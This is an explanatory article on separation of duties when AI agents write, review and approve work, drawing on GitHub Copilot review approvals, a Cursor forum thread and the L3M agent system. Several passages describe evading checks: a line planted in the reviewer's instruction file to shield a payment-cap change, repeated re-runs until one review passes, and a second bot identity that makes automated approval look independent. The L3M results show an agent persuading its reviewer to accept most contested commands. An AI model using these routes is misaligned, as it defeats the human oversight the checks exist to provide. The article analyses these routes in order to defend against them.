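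Token exchange also does not guarantee that permissions narrow along the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that a program can obtain a token with wider scopes than an agent earlier in the chain held. It proposes that each participant be able to pass on only permissions it has. ServiceNow's software can narrow permissions this way, first for the workflow, then for the agent and, for some tools, once more. But if an administrator gives an agent in the chain a fixed identity, all of that identity's roles apply and the requester's limits no longer do.

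Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, goes further and passes forbidden combinations down the chain along with the permissions. When one agent delegates to another, the second gets only the permissions that both have, and every forbidden pair that applies to either:

permissions = A₁ ∩ A₂, forbidden pairs = X₁ ∪ X₂

No agent can remove a forbidden pair that it inherits. Software outside the model compares each request with what the chain has already done. In tests that inserted an attacker's tool call directly, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded, this cut data theft on the AgentDojo tasks from 75–100% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

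For suppliers, the method is both too strict and too loose. It bans pairs of action types without checking whether they involve the same supplier, so a ban on "create supplier" with "release payment" would stop Bob from creating one supplier and paying a different one in the same session. It also keeps history only until the session ends, so it would miss the conflict between Bob's requests on Monday and Thursday.

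Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the path through successive exchanges. A chain can therefore fail when it crosses between vendors' products. Their draft proposes six ways to preserve and validate the path, some of which disclose only part of the chain. The draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it.

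### Applications that accept only one service account

An older accounting system may be unable to read a delegation token. It accepts one username and password from outside software, and that account's permissions alone determine which actions it allows.

Kumar and colleagues handle this case in their gateway. When a person asks for a tool that uses a service account, the gateway identifies the person, checks whether they may act through that account, and only then attaches the account's credential. It logs both the person and the account. The accounting system still receives only the service account's name and bases its own decision on that.

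The gateway controls access to the account as a whole. If the account can both create suppliers and release payments, everyone who may use it can do both. A company can fix this by creating separate accounts for suppliers and payments, if the application permits it, and letting each person use only the account that fits their job. Under a dynamic rule, however, Bob may use both accounts, so the gateway would also need a history of who requested what.

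The table assumes that the accounting system itself blocks none of these requests.

| Gateway set-up | Alice creates and pays through the agent | Bob creates and pays through the agent | Bob creates through the agent and pays through his own login |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account with both permissions, open to Alice and Bob | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two accounts, each open only to people with that duty | Payment refused | Allowed | Allowed |
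| Two accounts and a history in the gateway | Payment refused | Payment refused | Allowed |

Bob's own login never passes through the gateway, so that payment has to wait until somebody matches the logs. If the application permits only one account, the gateway could instead check each operation against the requester's duties. Somebody would then have to keep a copy of those duties outside the accounting system and update it whenever a person changes jobs.

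Every version also depends on keeping the service account's password inside the gateway. Kumar and colleagues load such credentials into the gateway in advance, so they never pass through the agent or the user's computer. If Dana still has the old password in a script, anyone who can run the script can reach the accounting system without the check.

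## Can a second agent count as the second person?

A second agent can catch mistakes, but it doesn't replace the second person if the same employee instructs both agents. Separation of duties requires two parties who are independent of each other in three ways. They need separate credentials, so that neither can use the other's login. They need separate direction, so that no single person instructs both. They also need separate judgement, so that they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

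Without anyone arranging it, Alice and Bob have their own passwords, neither takes orders from the other, and what looks normal to one may look odd to the other. With agents, somebody has to provide each of these three conditions deliberately.

A second agent can be separate from the first in its credentials, its judgement, or who directs it, and which of these matters most depends on what goes wrong. If an attacker uses hidden text in an email to take over one agent, separate credentials limit the damage. If one agent misreads an invoice, a second with separate judgement might notice. But if Alice wants to pay her own shell company, someone else needs to direct the second agent, because otherwise she can tell one agent to make the payment and the other to approve it.

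Code review is the easiest place to see this, because agents already do a lot of it. GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its site involve an agent. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can inspect before somebody merges it into the main version. A repository can require a set number of approvals before the merge, like the peer review that Amazon made mandatory after the AWS outage.

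Suppose Dana wants to change the code that caps the purchasing agent's payments, and the repository requires one approval. Priya is another developer. GitHub's AI tool, Copilot, can both write and review changes.

| Who writes and who approves | Separate credentials | Separate direction | Separate judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot writes for Dana, Dana approves | Yes | No | Partly |
| Copilot writes for Dana, Priya approves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
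| Copilot writes for Dana, Copilot's reviewer approves | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |
| Dana's two automations write and approve through one account | No | No | Doubtful |
| Dana's two automations write and approve through two accounts | Yes | No | Doubtful |

Dana's own review gets "partly" because she may well spot a bug in Copilot's code but is unlikely to object to raising the cap, which was her idea.

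### Dana's approval doesn't count

If a developer asks Copilot for a change, their own approval doesn't count toward the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and another reviewer has to approve it. The developer can still submit an approval, which GitHub didn't allow during an earlier preview of the coding agent.

This is a person-level check. An account-level check would compare Dana's account with Copilot's, find two different names and count her approval. GitHub can check the person because it records who requested the change. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) reports that release notes now use the same information to credit both Copilot and the developer who requested the change.

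The rule is also dynamic, since it lets Dana approve other people's changes and bars her only from supplying the required approval for a change she asked Copilot to make.

### Copilot's approval can count

Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval of a pull request count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that the feature is off by default and that administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. They can also limit which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone adds code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

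It isn't clear whether Copilot may approve changes that Copilot wrote. GitHub describes no exception for them in its guide to the reviewer, and states that Copilot's approval, when enabled, satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". GitHub has also extended full automatic reviews to pull requests from its coding agent. According to GitHub, the coding agent appears in release notes as "@copilot", while programs request reviews from "copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]". A check that only compared names would therefore let the reviewer approve the coding agent's work. Administrators should try this in a test repository before turning the feature on.

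If GitHub does allow it, the two rules together let the new payment cap through without anyone but Dana looking at it. Dana asks for the change, GitHub discounts her approval because she isn't independent, and Copilot supplies the one approval required. Requiring two approvals would mean Priya has to approve the change too, unless another bot can supply the second approval.

Dana may also be able to influence the reviewer. Copilot's reviewer reads its custom instructions from the branch under review, which is the copy of the code that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a convenience because developers can test new instructions before merging them. But to shield the change from scrutiny, Dana could have Copilot add a line to the instruction file saying that another team has already agreed the payment caps and reviewers needn't comment on them. The reviewer would read that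 line while assessing the change.

Repository administrators have two partial defences. They can stop reviews from using custom instructions, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), though this also removes useful guidance about the project. They could also exclude the instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve. Neither helps much if Dana is the repository's administrator, because she can turn on Copilot's approvals herself unless the organisation or enterprise controls that setting.

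She could also ask for another review. Separate runs of the same model can flag different bugs, so an agent that objects to the code once might not object the next time. Suppose it has a 60% chance of flagging a particular flaw on each run, and one clean run is enough for approval. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three runs misses the flaw is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Priya would remember that she had already refused. A company can give an agent a similar record by storing each refusal with a fingerprint of the refused code, and can send any second attempt at the same code to a person.

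Copilot can also approve a change without reviewing every file in it. It skips some file types, including those that list a program's dependencies, such as package.json. If Dana's change adds a malicious package there, Copilot won't have examined that file. Its overview comment lists the files it didn't review, but this helps only if somebody reads the list.

### A second account for the same work

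In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on the support forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user describes an automation that approves low-risk pull requests and assigns reviewers to riskier ones. It couldn't approve pull requests from the user's other Cursor automations. Those were mostly small documentation updates, which the user had hoped to approve automatically.

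According to the reply, GitHub doesn't let the same actor create and approve a pull request, and all Cursor automations run under one identity, "cursor[bot]". The user had thought of setting up a separate GitHub app with its own key to do the approving. That would work, according to the reply, but connecting the user's personal GitHub account would be easier. The automation that writes changes would then act under the user's name, while the one that approves them would still act as cursor[bot].

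Either workaround would satisfy the account-level check, because the two automations would have separate GitHub identities. But the same user would still have set up both, with the same instructions and probably the same models. Only the credentials would change, so the approving automation would still miss any mistake it would have missed while logged in as cursor[bot].

The personal-account option also makes the records more misleading. Automation both makes and approves the change, but an auditor would see a change by a named developer and an approval by a bot, which looks like a person's work checked by a tool.

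GitHub's block wasn't an especially good measure of independence either. The user complained about having to "manually click approve", which suggests that any person's click was enough, perhaps even that of the person who had configured both automations. If so, the check blocked an automated approval but accepted a manual one, although the same person controlled both sides in each case. A person-level check would need the name of the person behind each automation. A delegation token could carry that name if someone had requested the run, and for scheduled runs the company could record who controls the automation.

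Cursor has a request in its backlog to let users choose different identities for creating and reviewing changes. This would help users trace what each automation did, but it would also make it much easier to satisfy GitHub's check without a second person.

The user's goal was reasonable, though. A company may decide that correcting a spelling mistake in a manual doesn't need two people, and exempt those files openly so that an auditor can see and question the exemption. Adding a second bot account gets the same change merged but makes it look independently reviewed.

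### One agent builds, another runs

The case for splitting work between agents is stronger when the main danger is that an attacker takes control of one. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that makes separation of duties a design rule, so no party that can author an action may also authorise it. The system is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and gives each agent tokens that determine which files, networks and programs the agent can reach.

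One of their examples divides the job of turning source code into a running program:

1. The builder agent downloads the outside software the program needs. At this stage it can reach the network but can't see the company's source code.
2. It then compiles the source code, with no network access.
3. The parent agent, which manages both, hands the finished program to the runner agent, identified by a fingerprint of its exact contents.
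4. The runner executes it with no network access. It can't change the program or the source, and it can write only to a new output folder.

If hidden instructions take over the builder, it may produce harmful code but can't run it, and a runner taken over the same way can't alter the program it received. However, compiling code can run some of it, so the builder needs its own restrictions.

Separate credentials add protection here, unlike in the Cursor case, because each agent lacks a power that an attacker would need. But the runner doesn't act as a reviewer, because it executes whatever program the parent gives it without judging whether anyone should have built it. The parent also directs both agents, and a person directs the parent. If Dana asks for a harmful program, the builder can build it and the runner can run it, with both working as designed.

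Eisenach and colleagues describe the split between builder and runner as an optional pattern in L3M, but other splits apply to every agent. For example, an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself.

Another fixed rule concerns Makefiles, which list the commands for building software. An agent may edit one, but only a human can approve it for use, and any later edit cancels the approval. This ensures that a person has looked at the commands, but not that a second person has, because Dana could ask an agent to write the file and then approve it herself.

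### Do two models make different mistakes?

GitHub's account of how Copilot reviews code, which Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, starts from a simple calculation. If one reviewer has probability p of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of n independent reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 60%, two reviewers find the bug 84% of the time and three find it 94% of the time.

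The benefit of a second review depends on the reviewers failing independently. If a model always finds the same 60% of bugs, its first review catches as many on average as a review by a model with a 60% chance of finding each bug, but its second review adds nothing. GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run, and some bugs stayed hard for a given model to find however many times it ran.

Using a different model for the second agent helps modestly. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, separately and together, on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that, at a budget of $3 per review, the best set-up with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs and the two models together caught 66.2%. Using both models therefore cut the share of critical bugs missed by about an eighth,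 from 38.7% to 33.8%.

Because the budget was the same in both cases, the test doesn't show how much a second reviewer would help if the company paid for it in addition to the first. It also doesn't show whether a model is worse at finding bugs in its own code, which is more directly relevant when Copilot reviews code it wrote.

GitHub used the results to design three levels of review. It then measured them on real pull requests, 1.4 million for the experiments behind Lite and Balanced and 30,000 internal reviews for Max:

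| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 × GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 × GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 × GPT-6.1 Sol, 2 × Claude Opus 5.5, 2 × GPT-6 Astra |
| How findings are combined | Voting | GPT-6 Astra checks them | GPT-6.1 Sol checks them |
| Comments that pointed to real issues | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Real issues found (estimate) | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

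These are useful reviewers. Developers fixed about 76% of the critical problems that Max reported, and few companies could get a person to read every change within 12 minutes. But even Max missed about a third of the issues. The true share may be higher, because GitHub estimated it by comparing Copilot's findings with issues that other agents or people had raised, which leaves out any bug that everybody missed.

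Having several reviewers can also give a false impression of independence. GitHub described Balanced, Copilot's default review level, as using "three reviewer models", but all three are GPT-6.1 Sol. If the coding agent also ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, it would share whatever blind spots the reviewers have. An organisation can't switch the reviewer's model, but it can choose the Max level, which includes models from two providers.

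Voting removes false alarms, but it can also remove a correct objection from a single reviewer. In Lite, for example, Copilot publishes a comment only if enough reviewers report the same issue. If three independent reviewers each have a 60% chance of finding a bug, the chance that at least one finds it is 94%, but the chance that at least two do is only 65%. Separation of duties lets one person stop a transaction alone, so a company that uses several agents as an approval step should probably let any one of them send the change to a person, and accept the extra false alarms.

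### A reviewer that changes its mind

L3M also has an agent reviewer, and its test results show how often the reviewer yields to the agent. Before an agent runs a risky command, another model reads the command and the agent's stated reason, then judges whether the command is safe. If the reviewer judges it unsafe, the agent can drop the command, choose a safer method or defend its choice. If they still disagree, the system asks a human. If no human is available, the system follows a preset option, which is to refuse by default.

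The reviewer has no tools, so it can't carry out the command it is judging. By default it is a smaller model, but if nobody has configured one, the agent's own model does the reviewing. The proposer and reviewer are then separate in name only, because one model makes both judgements.

Eisenach and colleagues tested the reviewer on 37 technical tasks, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 did the work and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its shell commands. The reviewer judged about two-thirds of them safe at first. When the agent defended a command that the reviewer had called unsafe, the reviewer accepted it about nine times in ten. In the end, the reviewer had judged around 90% of the commands safe, and only 2.4% would have gone to a human for a decision.

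By that arithmetic, the reviewer reversed itself on nearly a quarter of all the commands. Those reversals might have been correct, because the tasks were ordinary technical work, so most of the commands were probably harmless, and the agent may have supplied facts that the reviewer lacked. But the reviewer may also have been too easy to persuade. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test that included harmful commands and counted how many the agent persuaded the reviewer to accept.

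Review led the agent to switch to a safer tool for about 6% of the reviewed commands and to withdraw another 2% after an objection. It required about 85% more calls to the models and 50% more text for them to process, but had no significant effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

The reviewer also depends on what the agent tells it. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's stated reason can leave out where a value came from. For example, the value might be a bank account number from a fraudulent email, but the reviewer would see only a plausible request to pay a caterer. The researchers call the review "defence in depth, not a boundary" and rely on the permission tokens to limit what the agent can do.

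### What a more independent checker would need

A company could build a better second agent than any of these. The agent would have its own login, with permission to approve or refuse work but not to write code or create suppliers. Another team would control its instructions, and the people whose work it checks couldn't edit them. It would run on a different provider's model from the first agent. A refusal would stand until the work changed or a person overruled it.

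Under that arrangement, Priya could in a sense be the second person even if she never sees Dana's change, because she would have made her decision in advance by writing the checker's instructions. As with Clark and Wilson's certified procedures, this works well for a fixed rule such as "refuse any cap above $500". It works less well for an instruction such as "refuse unreasonable changes", because the model decides what is unreasonable.

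The checker also needs evidence that the requester didn't supply. Suppose a second agent approves invoices, and Alice sends it one from her shell company. If it reads only that invoice, it can confirm that the figures add up but not that anyone delivered any food. It could also look for a delivery record from the employee who received the order, or for bank details that somebody confirmed by phone. Either would make the check much stronger, largely because it involves another person.

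Even this agent probably wouldn't count as the second person under NIST's rules, which refer to individuals. A company could describe the agent's check as part of a compensating control, but an auditor would want to know how often it misses a problem and who can change it.

A human reviewer doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study that GitHub cites, found that agent-written code contained more redundancy than human-written code and left more problems to clean up later, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. If Priya approves Dana's change because the code looks tidy, the change gets little scrutiny even though the company has separate credentials and separate direction.

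GitHub advises following Copilot's review with a human one. For code that controls payments, that could mean letting Copilot comment on every change without enabling its approvals. Priya would then have a list of likely bugs before she starts her review, and could spend more time considering whether the company wants a higher payment cap.
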